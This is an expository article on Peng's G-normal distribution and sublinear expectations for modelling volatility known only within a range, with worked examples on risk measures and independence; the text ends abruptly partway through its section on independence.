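# The G-Normal Distribution and Sublinear Expectation: Modelling a Quantity Whose Volatility Is Known Only Within a Range

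## Volatility known only within a range

The G-normal distribution is a model for a quantity that averages zero and whose volatility, roughly the typical size of its swings, may lie anywhere between two bounds and may change over time. Shige Peng, a mathematician at Shandong University in China, introduced it in *G-Expectation, G-Brownian Motion and Related Stochastic Calculus of Itô Type* (2006). It is the counterpart of the bell-shaped normal distribution for cases where the correct probabilities are unknown. In this model, the expected value of a function of the quantity is the highest average produced by any set of probabilities the model allows. Much of the early motivation came from finance, where traders have to price contracts without knowing how much a share price will swing.

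### The ordinary vocabulary

A random variable $X$ is a number that depends on chance, such as tomorrow's change in a share price. Its law, or distribution, gives the probability of each range of values. Its expectation $E[X]$ is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. Its variance is the average squared distance from the expectation, and its standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The volatility of a quantity that builds up over time is the standard deviation it accumulates in one unit of time.

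The normal law with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, written $N(0,\sigma^2)$, has the familiar bell curve as its density. Under it, the average of any function $\varphi$ of $X$ is

$$E[\varphi(X)] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\varphi(x)\,e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}\,dx .$$

Such a $\varphi$ is called a test function. It represents a question about $X$ or the payoff of a contract that depends on $X$. For example, with $\varphi(x)=x^2$ the formula gives the variance.

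Brownian motion is a random continuous path that starts at zero. Its movements over non-overlapping time intervals are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. With volatility $\sigma$, the movement over an interval of length $t$ has variance $\sigma^2 t$, so the position at time 1 has the law $N(0,\sigma^2)$.

### Risk and uncertainty

All of this assumes that the probability distribution is known. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight proposed reserving the word "risk" for cases where people know the distribution of outcomes, either by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for the rest, and explained that the distribution is usually unknown because the situation is too unusual to group with similar cases. An insurer of thousands of comparable houses faces risk, while someone judging whether customers will want a product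 that does not exist yet faces uncertainty, now often called Knightian uncertainty or ambiguity.

In an example from Peng (2010), *Nonlinear Expectations and Stochastic Calculus under Uncertainty*, a banker fills a box with 100 white, black and yellow balls. The players are told only that there are as many white balls as black, and that there are between 20 and 25 of each. A white ball counts as 1, a black one as −1 and a yellow one as 0. The mean of a draw is therefore zero whatever the composition of the box. The variance is the share of balls that are not yellow, which is between 0.4 and 0.5. The players know the mean exactly but the variance only within a range, as with a G-normal variable.

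The distinction matters when two parties are on opposite sides of a contract. Suppose one must pay the other the square of $X$. A payer who wants enough money to cover the average payment whichever law holds needs the highest average, while a cautious recipient counts on only the lowest. A single set of odds gives both parties the same number, so this difference is lost. Knight thought the distinction often doesn't matter in practice when a single case is at stake, since people turn their opinion into odds and act on them. That is a fair point against building a whole theory on the distinction, but it concerns one person making one decision.

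Peng's motive is close to Knight's. People usually justify using a normal distribution in practice by treating the quantity as the sum of many independent and identical trials. In his 2010 book, Peng objects that such trials are impossible to arrange for most processes that unfold in real time. He calls the use of normal distributions without this justification, especially in finance, an abuse that others had already criticised.

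### What "between 1 and 2" can mean

Suppose we know only that $X$ has mean zero and volatility between 1 and 2. This statement has at least three interpretations, which lead to different mathematics.

Here the volatility is a fixed but unknown constant $\sigma$ between 1 and 2, so the candidate laws are the normal laws $N(0,\sigma^2)$ with $\sigma$ in that interval. This is an ordinary parameter estimation problem. With enough observations that share the same $\sigma$, we can estimate it as precisely as we like.

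**The volatility may be a random number with a known law.** If it is 1 or 2 with equal probability, $X$ again has a single law, a mixture of two normal distributions. The mixture has fatter tails than a normal law of the same variance (its average fourth power is 25.5, against 18.75), but it is still risk in Knight's sense because the probabilities are known.

The known range does not determine a probability law for the volatility, and different choices of law can give different averages of $X^2$. The average is 1 if the volatility is 1 and 4 if it is 2, so equal chances of the two give 2.5. Taking the midpoint, 1.5, as the volatility gives 2.25. Spreading the probability evenly over all volatilities from 1 to 2 gives $7/3$, about 2.33, while spreading it evenly over all variances from 1 to 4, which seems to express the same ignorance, gives 2.5 again. Nothing in the original information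 favours any of these choices, so anyone who answers with one number strictly between 1 and 4 claims knowledge that nobody has. The claim becomes stronger with repetition. If the volatility is drawn independently each day, with equal chances of 1 and 2, the average of the daily squares must settle near 2.5 in the long run, but this firm prediction relies on an assumption made for convenience, without evidence of how the volatility is drawn.

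Peng's lecture notes *G-Brownian Motion and Dynamic Risk Measure under Volatility Uncertainty* (2007) describe a risk supervisor who cannot decide which probability to use, and so takes the highest average loss over the whole set of candidates. If the loss is $X^2$ and the volatility of $X$ lies between 1 and 2, that highest average is 4. Someone still has to justify the bounds, but the approach requires no assumption about how volatility behaves within them.

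If the random reading also leaves the law of the volatility open, it gives the same highest average as the fixed reading. *Semi-G-normal* (Li, Kulperger and Yu, 2021), written to explain the G-normal distribution to statisticians, proves this for a volatility that is independent of the bell-shaped noise it multiplies. To see why, let $m(\sigma)$ be the average of a given test function under the normal law with volatility $\sigma$. A random volatility gives a weighted average of the values $m(\sigma)$, which cannot exceed the largest of them.

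The volatility may change over time within its bounds, for example from 2 this morning to 1 this afternoon. There is no probability law for how it changes. It may depend on what has happened so far, and the only restriction apart from the bounds is that it cannot depend on the future. Probabilists call such a volatility adapted. The G-normal distribution formalises this reading of the range.

Change over time does not by itself add anything for normal noise. If the volatility is 1 in the first period and 2 in the second by a schedule laid down in advance, the sum of the two movements is normal with variance $1+4=5$, exactly as if the volatility had been $\sqrt{2.5}\approx 1.58$ throughout. What makes the difference is the reaction to the past, and two tosses of a fair coin are enough to see it. Let each toss move a counter up or down by the current volatility, and let the volatility follow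 this rule: start at 2, stay at 2 after a move up, drop to 1 after a move down. The counter ends at 4, 0, −1 or −3, each with probability one quarter. The average is zero, as it should be. The average cube is

$$\tfrac14\,(64+0-1-27)=9 .$$

If the volatilities do not depend on the tosses, the end positions are symmetric around zero and the average cube is 0. Reversing the rule (volatility 1 after a move up, 2 after a move down) gives an average cube of −9. So a volatility that depends on past moves can skew the outcome in either direction, even though each move is a fair toss. No normal distribution with mean zero has this skew, because all of them are symmetric.

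The ban on looking ahead matters just as much. If the volatility could be 2 whenever the coin is about to land up and 1 whenever it is about to land down, each toss would gain 0.5 on average instead of zero. Li and colleagues show the same failure for normal noise multiplied by a volatility between the bounds. The highest average of the supposedly mean-zero quantity rises to half the width of the volatility range times the average absolute value of the noise. For bounds of 1 and 2, that is about 0.40.

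People easily confuse the fixed and adapted readings, partly because of the notation. Peng writes the G-normal distribution as $\mathcal N(0,[\underline\sigma^2,\overline\sigma^2])$, which looks like shorthand for the family of normal laws with variances in the bracket. Li and colleagues list this first among the common misunderstandings. The actual set of laws is much larger and includes lopsided ones like the coin example. The confusion survives because both readings give the same answer to many everyday questions. For $X^2$, and for any other test function whose graph bends upwards everywhere, the highest average on either reading is the one under the normal law with the highest volatility.

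A dealer who assumes that the unknown volatility is constant can lose money on some barrier options, whose payment depends on whether a price crosses a set level before some date. Lyons (1995), in *Uncertain volatility and the risk-free synthesis of derivatives*, gives an example in which a dealer might price the contract at every fixed volatility in the interval and keep the highest price. In this example, that price is always too low to cover the seller without risk if the volatility may vary within the interval.

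Under the fixed reading, a long record gives a precise estimate of the volatility, but under the adapted reading, even a thousand days at volatility 1 do not rule out volatility 2 tomorrow. The adapted reading is a modelling choice that is needlessly pessimistic for a quantity whose volatility is stable, but suits one whose volatility has a record of shifting without warning.

### Where the model came from

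The idea of a volatility that varies between two bounds is about a decade older than the G-normal distribution. The Black–Scholes formula, the standard way to price options, takes one volatility as its input. In *Pricing and hedging derivative securities in markets with uncertain volatilities*, Avellaneda, Levy and Paras (1995) replaced this single value with an interval and proposed taking its ends from extreme values in the option market or in past prices. The highest and lowest defensible prices of a contract then solve a nonlinear differential equation. Avellaneda and colleagues describe how the volatility in this equation is always at one of the two extremes, depending on whether the contract's value curves upwards or downwards at that point. An unpublished manuscript by Avellaneda, Levy and Paras (1994) perhaps describes the setting most plainly, using a tree of possible prices in which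 every node can have its own probabilities, so the volatility can take any value in the range at each step. Lyons's paper, in the same issue of *Applied Mathematical Finance* as the 1995 article, allowed for several securities at once and for bounds that depend on prices and time.

Peng's approach did not begin with these methods for pricing contracts. In 1997 he introduced the g-expectation (with a small g), a nonlinear way of averaging within an ordinary probability model with a given Brownian motion. It handles uncertainty about the drift, the steady trend of a path, better than uncertainty about volatility. *Function spaces and capacity related to a Sublinear Expectation* (Denis, Hu and Peng, 2008) explains why. When only the drift is uncertain, the candidate laws can typically all be defined relative to one common law. This fails when the volatility is uncertain. The sum of the squares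 of a path's tiny movements over one unit of time approaches the squared volatility as the steps get finer. This limit is certain to be 1 under volatility 1 and 4 under volatility 2, so each law gives probability zero to the paths that the other produces. A single g-expectation therefore cannot cover a range of volatilities.

Peng responded by dropping the underlying probability model. He presented the G-expectation in a paper for the 2005 Abel Symposium, posted it in January 2006, and published it in the proceedings in 2007. He started from the heat equation, the classical diffusion equation, which also gives averages under the normal law. He added a parameter and used the altered equation to define a new distribution. G is his name for the function through which the volatility bounds enter the equation. From that distribution he built a process in time, the G-Brownian motion, without assuming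 any probability law beforehand. Laurent Denis and Claude Martini had meanwhile approached volatility uncertainty quite differently. Peng learned of their work when he presented his own at a workshop in Évry in July 2006. His paper with Denis and Hu later connected the two approaches by showing that the G-expectation is the highest average over a specific set of ordinary laws on paths.

### The running example

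From here on, $X$ is a G-normal variable with volatility between $\underline\sigma=1$ and $\overline\sigma=2$, so its variance lies between 1 and 4. This is written $X\sim\mathcal N(0,[1,4])$, with the range of variances in brackets. $X$ can be pictured as the percentage change in a share price over one day. In his first paper, Peng fixed the highest volatility at 1 and let only the lowest vary, so under that convention $X$ corresponds to $2Y$, where $Y$ has volatility between $\tfrac12$ and 1.

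For an ordinary law $P$, $E_P[\varphi(X)]$ denotes the average of $\varphi(X)$ under $P$. The upper expectation $\hat{\mathbb E}[\varphi(X)]$ is the highest such average over all the laws that the model admits. The lower expectation needs no symbol of its own: the lowest average of $\varphi(X)$ is minus the highest average of $-\varphi(X)$, that is, $-\hat{\mathbb E}[-\varphi(X)]$. For the mean and the variance of the running example,

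$$\hat{\mathbb E}[X]=-\hat{\mathbb E}[-X]=0,\qquad \hat{\mathbb E}[X^2]=4,\qquad -\hat{\mathbb E}[-X^2]=1 .$$

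## Sublinear expectation: the highest average over a set of laws

So far we have started with a set of laws and defined the upper expectation from it. Peng's theory instead starts with a rule $\hat{\mathbb E}$ that assigns a number to every payoff and is required to have four properties. The existence of a corresponding set of laws then follows as a theorem. This order is useful because the laws behind a G-normal variable are many and hard to list, while a single equation determines their highest averages.

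### The four axioms

Let $\Omega$ be the set of possible outcomes. A payoff is a function that attaches a number to each outcome, and $\mathcal H$ is the collection of payoffs under consideration. It must contain every constant, and adding two of its payoffs, multiplying one by a number or taking an absolute value must not lead outside it. A sublinear expectation is a function $\hat{\mathbb E}$ from $\mathcal H$ to the real numbers with these properties, for all payoffs $U$ and $V$ in $\mathcal H$:

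1. Monotonicity: if $U\ge V$ in every outcome, then $\hat{\mathbb E}[U]\ge\hat{\mathbb E}[V]$.
2. Constant preservation: $\hat{\mathbb E}[c]=c$ for every constant $c$.
3. Subadditivity: $\hat{\mathbb E}[U+V]\le\hat{\mathbb E}[U]+\hat{\mathbb E}[V]$.
4. Positive homogeneity: $\hat{\mathbb E}[\lambda U]=\lambda\,\hat{\mathbb E}[U]$ for every number $\lambda\ge 0$.

Suppose $U$ is a bill whose amount depends on the outcome, and $\hat{\mathbb E}[U]$ is the reserve the debtor sets aside for it. If one bill is at least as large as another in every outcome, its reserve is at least as large too. The reserve for a bill of fixed size equals the bill. The reserve for two bills together is at most the sum of their separate reserves, and doubling a bill doubles its reserve.

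The highest average over any set of laws has all four properties. Only subadditivity needs an argument. It holds because $U+V$ must be averaged under a single law, while the highest averages of $U$ and $V$ may come from different laws. In the running example, $X^2$ needs a reserve of 4 and $-X^2$ a "reserve" of $-1$. These add up to 3, although the two payoffs always cancel, so their sum needs no reserve. An ordinary expectation satisfies axiom 3 with equality.

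Two consequences of the axioms come up often. The first is that the lower expectation $-\hat{\mathbb E}[-U]$ never exceeds the upper expectation $\hat{\mathbb E}[U]$, because putting $V=-U$ in axiom 3 gives $0\le\hat{\mathbb E}[U]+\hat{\mathbb E}[-U]$. The second is cash translatability, $\hat{\mathbb E}[U+c]=\hat{\mathbb E}[U]+c$ for any constant $c$. Axioms 2 and 3 give $\hat{\mathbb E}[U+c]\le\hat{\mathbb E}[U]+c$. Applying them again to $U=(U+c)+(-c)$ gives the reverse inequality, $\hat{\mathbb E}[U]\le\hat{\mathbb E}[U+c]-c$.

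These axioms are still the usual starting point. For example, *Nonlinear Information Theory* (2026) builds on them a theory of communication under uncertain distributions.

### The box of balls in numbers

In Peng's box of 100 balls, let $\xi$ be the value of the draw (1 for white, $-1$ for black, 0 for yellow) and $p$ the share of balls that are not yellow. Then $\xi$ takes the values 1 and $-1$ with probability $p/2$ each, and

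$$\hat{\mathbb E}[\varphi(\xi)]=\max_{0.4\le p\le 0.5}\Big\{\tfrac p2\big(\varphi(1)+\varphi(-1)\big)+(1-p)\,\varphi(0)\Big\}.$$

For a fixed test function $\varphi$, the expression in braces is linear in $p$, so its highest and lowest values occur at the ends of the interval.

| Payoff | Average at $p=0.4$ | Average at $p=0.5$ | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\xi$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
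| $\xi^2$ | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| $1-\xi^2$ (pays 1 on yellow) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 1 on white, otherwise 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The worst composition of the box depends on the payoff. It is $p=0.5$ for someone who owes $\xi^2$ and $p=0.4$ for someone who owes 1 on a yellow ball. A banker who owes both $\xi^2$ and $1-\xi^2$, and reserves for the worst case of each separately, sets aside $0.5+0.6=1.1$, although the total debt is always exactly 1.

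A box of 100 balls has only six possible compositions ($p=0.40,0.42,\dots,0.50$), while the formula allows every $p$ in the interval. Both sets give the same upper expectations, and so do the two end compositions alone. So different sets of laws can produce the same sublinear expectation.

### From the axioms back to a set of laws

Every sublinear expectation is the highest value over a family of linear ones. That is, there are linear expectations $E_\theta$, with $\theta$ ranging over some index set, such that

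$$\hat{\mathbb E}[U]=\max_{\theta}E_\theta[U]\qquad\text{for every payoff }U\text{ in }\mathcal H .$$

Peng traces this representation theorem to Peter Huber's work on robust statistics (1981), which covered the case of finitely many outcomes. The proof uses the family of all linear functions $E$ on $\mathcal H$ that never exceed $\hat{\mathbb E}$. No member can give $U$ more than $\hat{\mathbb E}[U]$, so it remains to show that, for each $U$, some member satisfies $E[U] = \hat{\mathbb E}[U]$.

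Start on the line of multiples of $U$ and define $\ell(aU)=a\,\hat{\mathbb E}[U]$. For $a\ge0$ this equals $\hat{\mathbb E}[aU]$ by axiom 4. For $a<0$,

$$\ell(aU)=-|a|\,\hat{\mathbb E}[U]\le|a|\,\hat{\mathbb E}[-U]=\hat{\mathbb E}[aU],$$

because the lower expectation never exceeds the upper one. So $\ell$ is linear and stays below $\hat{\mathbb E}$ on the line. The Hahn–Banach theorem, a basic result of functional analysis, allows us to extend such a function to all of $\mathcal H$ while keeping it linear and below $\hat{\mathbb E}$. The extension $E$ still satisfies $E[U]=\hat{\mathbb E}[U]$.

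We still need to check that $E$ is an expectation. If $V\ge0$, then $E[V]=-E[-V]\ge-\hat{\mathbb E}[-V]\ge0$, so $E$ is monotone. For a constant $c$, we have $E[c]\le c$ and $E[-c]\le-c$, so $E[c]=c$.

Hahn–Banach guarantees that the right $E$ exists without constructing it, but for the box we can find the whole family by hand. A linear expectation on payoffs of $\xi$ is given by three probabilities, one for each colour. If it is at most $\hat{\mathbb E}$ on both $\xi$ and $-\xi$, white and black must have equal probability. If it is also at most $\hat{\mathbb E}$ on $\xi^2$ and $-\xi^2$, the probability $p$ of "not yellow" must lie between 0.4 and 0.5. Every value in that interval is allowed, including $p=0.45$, which would need 22.5 white balls. The theorem therefore gives the largest set of laws compatible with the upper expectations, which may be larger than the set we began with.

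### When the laws are ordinary ones

A linear expectation gives each event a probability, which is the expectation of the payoff that is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. These probabilities add up over finitely many mutually exclusive events. Ordinary probability theory also requires them to add up over an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events, a property called countable additivity, which the four axioms do not guarantee.

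Let the outcomes be the whole numbers $1,2,3,\dots$, and let $\hat{\mathbb E}[U]$ be the least upper bound of a bounded payoff $U$, which is the most cautious reserve possible. Take $U(n)=1-1/n$, so that $\hat{\mathbb E}[U]=1$. By the representation theorem, some linear expectation averages $U$ to exactly 1. No ordinary law can do that, because it must give positive probability to some number $n$, where the payoff is below 1. The linear expectation that reaches 1 gives probability zero to each number and probability one to all of them together. Such a probability is only finitely additive.

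An extra condition rules it out. Peng (2010), in *Tightness, weak compactness of nonlinear expectations and application to CLT*, calls a sublinear expectation regular if $\hat{\mathbb E}[U_n]$ falls to 0 whenever the payoffs $U_n$ decrease to 0 in every outcome. The least-upper-bound rule is not regular, because the payoff that is 1 from $n$ onwards and 0 before it falls to 0 at every outcome as $n$ grows, yet its upper expectation stays at 1. If $\hat{\mathbb E}$ is regular, each $E_\theta$ below it is regular too, and the Daniell–Stone theorem then represents each $E_\theta$ by a unique countably additive law.

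For a single variable the condition holds automatically, at least with the test functions that Peng uses. These are the functions that satisfy

$$|\varphi(x)-\varphi(y)|\le C\,(1+|x|^m+|y|^m)\,|x-y|$$

for some constants $C$ and $m$. They include all polynomials and the payoffs of standard options. His collection $\mathcal H$ contains $\varphi(U)$ whenever it contains $U$, so all these averages are finite. Now let test functions $\varphi_n$ decrease to 0 and pick a large number $N$. For $|x|\le N$, $\varphi_n$ is at most its maximum $k_n$ on that interval, which shrinks to 0 as $n$ grows. For $|x|>N$, $\varphi_n(x)\le\varphi_1(x)\le\varphi_1(x)|x|/N$. Hence

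$$\hat{\mathbb E}[\varphi_n(U)]\le k_n+\frac1N\,\hat{\mathbb E}\big[\varphi_1(U)\,|U|\big].$$

Letting first $n$ and then $N$ grow makes the right-hand side as small as we like.

So the laws of $X$ in the running example are ordinary distributions on the line. For a whole collection of variables, *On nonlinear weak law of large numbers* (2025) points out that in general only finitely additive measures are certain to exist, so sets of laws on paths need a separate proof. For continuous payoffs, Denis and colleagues prove that the highest average over a set of ordinary laws is regular exactly when the set is relatively compact. On the line, this means that for any small $\varepsilon$, one bounded interval must hold at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the probability under every law in the set. The laws of $X$ meet this condition because their variance is at most 4, which limits the probability of a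 value more than 20 away from zero to $4/20^2=0.01$ under every law.

### The distribution of a variable

Under a sublinear expectation, Peng defines the distribution of $U$ as the function that takes each test function to its upper expectation,

$$\mathbb F_U[\varphi]=\hat{\mathbb E}[\varphi(U)] .$$

Two variables $U$ and $V$ are identically distributed, written $U\overset{d}{=}V$, if $\mathbb F_U[\varphi]=\mathbb F_V[\varphi]$ for every test function $\varphi$. They may be defined on different sets of outcomes. $\mathbb F_U$ is itself a sublinear expectation on test functions of the line, so the representation theorem gives a set of laws for $U$. Identically distributed variables have the same largest set of laws, as shown in the box.

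Four numbers give a first summary of a distribution:

$$\overline\mu=\hat{\mathbb E}[U],\qquad\underline\mu=-\hat{\mathbb E}[-U],\qquad\overline\sigma^2=\hat{\mathbb E}[U^2],\qquad\underline\sigma^2=-\hat{\mathbb E}[-U^2].$$

Peng calls $[\underline\mu,\overline\mu]$ the mean-uncertainty and $[\underline\sigma^2,\overline\sigma^2]$ the variance-uncertainty. The second name fits only when the mean is zero, because $\underline\sigma^2$ and $\overline\sigma^2$ are the lowest and highest averages of $U^2$, without subtracting the square of the mean. The ball and $X$ both have $\underline\mu=\overline\mu=0$, and their variance-uncertainties are $[0.4,0.5]$ and $[1,4]$ respectively.

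These four values do not determine the distribution. Let $Z$ be $s$ or $-s$ on the toss of a fair coin, where $s$ is an unknown number between 1 and 2. Then $Z$ has the same four values as $X$, but the upper expectation of $Z^4$ is $2^4=16$, while that of $X^4$ is $3\cdot2^4=48$, the fourth moment of the normal law with volatility 2. Someone who used the coin model to set a reserve for $X^4$ would set aside only a third of what is needed.

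### What "mean-free" means

A variable $Y$ is mean-free if $\hat{\mathbb E}[Y]=\hat{\mathbb E}[-Y]=0$. In that case, for every payoff $U$ and every number $\alpha$, positive or negative,

$$\hat{\mathbb E}[U+\alpha Y]=\hat{\mathbb E}[U].$$

The proof uses little more than subadditivity. Axiom 4 gives $\hat{\mathbb E}[\alpha Y]=0$ for either sign of $\alpha$, since a negative multiple of $Y$ is a positive multiple of $-Y$. Then

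$$\hat{\mathbb E}[U+\alpha Y]\le\hat{\mathbb E}[U]+\hat{\mathbb E}[\alpha Y]=\hat{\mathbb E}[U]
\quad\text{and}\quad
\hat{\mathbb E}[U]\le\hat{\mathbb E}[U+\alpha Y]+\hat{\mathbb E}[-\alpha Y]=\hat{\mathbb E}[U+\alpha Y].$$

Conversely, if adding any multiple of $Y$ leaves every upper expectation unchanged, then taking $U=0$ and $\alpha=\pm1$ gives $\hat{\mathbb E}[Y]=\hat{\mathbb E}[-Y]=0$. So the property is equivalent to the definition. In terms of laws, $Y$ has mean zero under every law in the set, so adding it to $U$ changes neither which law gives the highest average nor the value of that average.

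One of the two conditions alone is not enough. If all we know about $Y$ is that its mean lies between $-1$ and 0, then $\hat{\mathbb E}[Y]=0$ but $\hat{\mathbb E}[-Y]=1$. The reserve for $U=-Y$ is therefore 1, and adding $Y$ reduces it to 0.

The proof works however $U$ and $Y$ are related. In the box, $\xi^2+10\xi$ has upper expectation 0.5, just like $\xi^2$, although its possible values are 11, 0 and $-9$. For a share price whose change is mean-free, buying or selling a fixed number of shares alongside a contract therefore does not alter the contract's highest average cost. The number $\alpha$ must be fixed. If it can depend on the outcome, we can take $\alpha=Y$, and the added term becomes $Y^2$, whose upper expectation is 4 in the running example.

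### Capital requirements and selling prices

Economists arrived at the same axioms from the practical question of how much capital a bank should hold. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four desirable properties for a measure of risk and called measures that have them coherent. In Peng's account a supervisor first decides which financial positions are acceptable. The acceptable set must include the empty position but not a certain loss of 1. Any position that does at least as well as an acceptable one in every outcome must also be acceptable, and so must positive multiples and mixtures of acceptable positions. The risk of a position $W$ is then the least amount of cash that makes it acceptable:

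$$\rho(W)=\inf\{m:\ m+W\text{ is acceptable}\}.$$

Subadditivity follows because sums of acceptable positions are acceptable. If $m$ makes one position acceptable and $n$ makes another acceptable, then $m+n$ makes the two together acceptable.

Setting $\hat{\mathbb E}[U]=\rho(-U)$ turns every coherent risk measure $\rho$ into a sublinear expectation, and $\rho(W)=\hat{\mathbb E}[-W]$ reverses the conversion. The two differ only in sign, because $\rho$ acts on gains and $\hat{\mathbb E}$ on losses. A banker who owes $\xi^2$ holds the position $-\xi^2$, so the capital requirement is $\rho(-\xi^2)=\hat{\mathbb E}[\xi^2]=0.5$. By the representation theorem, every coherent capital rule works like a stress test, taking the worst average loss over some set of scenarios, each of which is a probability law.

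The axioms exclude some rules that people use, such as Value-at-Risk. At the 5 per cent level, this is the smallest loss that a position exceeds with probability at most 5 per cent. Suppose two independent loans each lose 100 with probability 0.04. The Value-at-Risk of each is 0. The probability that at least one fails is $1-0.96^2=0.0784$, so the Value-at-Risk of the pair is 100, and subadditivity fails. *Coherent Risk Measures and Upper Previsions* (Pelessoni and Vicig, 2001) shows that a person who charges the Value-at-Risk for taking on positions can be certain to lose money.

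Positive homogeneity is the easiest axiom to dispute. Selling a tenth of a company moves the share price more than selling a hundred shares, so a position a thousand times larger can be more than a thousand times as risky. Keeping convexity and dropping homogeneity gives the wider class of convex risk measures, which Peng mentions and then sets aside. I think assuming homogeneity loses little for the G-normal distribution, because the problem comes from trades that move the price, not from uncertainty about the volatility.

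Statisticians and philosophers of probability had the same functional earlier under other names. Huber called it the upper expectation. Peter Walley, who developed the fullest theory of imprecise probabilities (1991), called it the upper prevision and read it as a price: the upper prevision of an uncertain reward is the lowest price at which a person would be willing to sell it. Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, traces this approach through Williams's work of 1975 to Bruno de Finetti, who had assumed that a person has one fair price for everything. On a linear space of bounded payoffs, Walley's conditions are axioms 3 and 4 plus the requirement that the price never exceeds the largest possible reward. These give monotonicity as well: if $U\le V$, then

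$$\hat{\mathbb E}[U]\le\hat{\mathbb E}[V]+\hat{\mathbb E}[U-V]\le\hat{\mathbb E}[V],$$

since $U-V$ is never positive. Pelessoni and Vicig prove that, apart from interest, a coherent risk measure is exactly a coherent upper prevision of the position with its sign reversed. Fröhlich and Williamson (2022), in *Risk Measures and Upper Probabilities*, build on the same equivalence to replace the average loss in machine learning with a more cautious figure.

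The algebra is the same whether the number describes what one person would accept, as Walley's does, or is the highest average over laws that might hold, as Peng's is. Peng does not claim that the axioms or the representation theorem are new. He says, with some caution, that he believed his notions of distribution and independence for such expectations were new.

### Why not start from probabilities?

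Probabilities are more familiar than expectations, but in ordinary theory each determines the other, so Martin (2022), in *Imprecise-Probabilistic Foundations of Statistics*, tells his students that which to start from is a matter of taste. With a set of laws, the counterpart of probability is the upper probability $c(A)$, the highest probability that any law in the set gives to the event $A$. Upper expectations determine upper probabilities, but upper probabilities don't always determine upper expectations, because two sets of laws can agree on the upper probability of every event and still disagree on the upper expectation of some payoff. This is Peng's main reason for starting from expectations.

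The loss of information comes from the same source as subadditivity. We can rebuild a kind of expectation from upper probabilities with the Choquet integral, which for a payoff $U\ge0$ is

$$\int_0^\infty c(U\ge t)\,dt .$$

Under a single law, this integral is the ordinary average. With several laws, the integral uses whichever law makes $U\ge t$ most likely at each threshold $t$, whereas $\hat{\mathbb E}[U]$ uses the same law for all thresholds. The integral is therefore at least as large as the upper expectation and sometimes strictly larger, but the upper probabilities alone don't determine the difference.

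Peng adds the more philosophical reason that one can compute the mean of $\varphi(x_i)$ directly from a sample $x_1,\dots,x_N$, without first estimating probabilities. This reason is weaker, since the same sample gives relative frequencies just as easily.

Starting from expectations also has the drawback that the axioms on $\mathcal H$ do not directly give the upper probability of an event such as $X$ reaching 3. The payoff that is 1 when $X$ reaches 3 and 0 otherwise jumps, so it is not among Peng's test functions. We have to find this upper probability from the representing laws, or approximate the payoff from above with continuous payoffs that rise from 0 to 1 ever more steeply just below 3.

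## Independence when the law is uncertain

The sum of independent copies of a normal random variable is also normal, and Peng defines the G-normal distribution by the same property. This definition requires a notion of independence that applies to a whole set of probability laws.

Under a single law, X and Y are independent if their joint probabilities are the products of the separate ones. Equivalently, learning the value of X leaves the law of Y unchanged. De Cooman, Miranda and Zaffalon point out in *Independent Natural Extension* that the two descriptions are no longer equivalent when a set of laws replaces the single law. Peng generalises the second description.

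### Two moves

A variable $Y$ is independent from $X$ in Peng's sense if, for every test function $\varphi$ of two variables,

$$\hat{\mathbb E}[\varphi(X,Y)]=\hat{\mathbb E}\Big[\hat{\mathbb E}[\varphi(x,Y)]_{x=X}\Big].$$

To evaluate the right-hand side, hold $x$ fixed and find the upper expectation of $\varphi(x,Y)$. This gives a number $h(x)$ for each $x$. Then take the upper expectation of $h(X)$. If both variables have the same set of possible laws $F_\theta$, the formula becomes

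$$\sup_{\theta_1}\int\Big[\sup_{\theta_2}\int\varphi(x,y)\,F_{\theta_2}(dy)\Big]F_{\theta_1}(dx).$$

We choose the best $\theta_2$ inside the integral over $x$, so it may depend on $x$. We can imagine someone who picks a law for $X$, sees the value of $X$, and then picks a law for $Y$ from the full set, whatever that value was.

Under the product of one fixed law with itself, the chooser picks $\theta$ only once, and both variables follow $F_\theta$ independently in the ordinary sense. In the nested formula, the chooser picks again after seeing $X$. The chooser can still repeat the first $\theta$ regardless of $X$, so the nested formula never gives a smaller number. If the set contains only one law, the two formulas agree.

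Peng also uses the nested formula to define a joint distribution for any two sublinear distributions, so a pair with the required distributions and direction of independence always exists. An independent copy of $X$ is a variable that has the same distribution as $X$ and is independent from $X$. In a sequence of independent variables, each one must be independent from all its predecessors taken together. Li and colleagues note that independence from the immediate predecessor is not enough, because the variable might still depend on an earlier one.

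### An example with a direction

Let $X$ and $Y$ each have the same distribution as the coin step $Z$ of the previous section, which is $s$ or $-s$ with equal probability for some size $s$ between 1 and 2. Peng's example of asymmetry uses the payoff $XY^2$.

Suppose $Y$ is independent from $X$, and hold $x$ fixed. If $x$ is positive, $xY^2$ has its highest average when $Y^2$ does, which gives $4x$. If $x$ is negative, the best choice is the smallest step, which gives $x$. With $x^+$ for the larger of $x$ and 0, both cases read $h(x)=x+3x^+$. Adding a mean-free variable doesn't change an upper expectation, so

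$$\hat{\mathbb E}[XY^2]=\hat{\mathbb E}[X+3X^+]=(4-1)\,\hat{\mathbb E}[X^+]=3 .$$

The last step holds because $X^+$ equals $s$ half the time, so its highest average is 1, at $s=2$.

Suppose instead that $X$ is independent from $Y$. For each fixed $y$, the upper expectation of $Xy^2$ is 0, because $X$ is mean-free and $y^2$ is a constant. So $\hat{\mathbb E}[XY^2]=0$. Here the chooser sees $Y$ before setting the size of $X$, but this doesn't help, because $X$ averages zero whatever its size.

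### The sum of two steps

The direction of independence has a visible effect on the sum. In the expansion

$$(X+Y)^3=X^3+3X^2Y+3XY^2+Y^3,$$

every term except $3XY^2$ is mean-free when $Y$ is independent from $X$. The upper expectation of the cube is therefore $3\cdot3=9$. The reactive rule from the opening section (size 2 after a move up, 1 after a move down) reaches exactly this value, so no admissible rule does better. To see how the value depends on the rule, let the first step have size $s$, and the second size $a$ after a move up and $b$ after a move down. The average cube is then

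$$\tfrac{3s}{2}\,(a^2-b^2).$$

It is 0 whenever $a=b$, that is, when the choice of sizes does not depend on the first toss. Drawing the sizes at random, separately from the tosses, also gives 0, because each draw contributes 0.

Four ways of combining two coin steps give these upper expectations:

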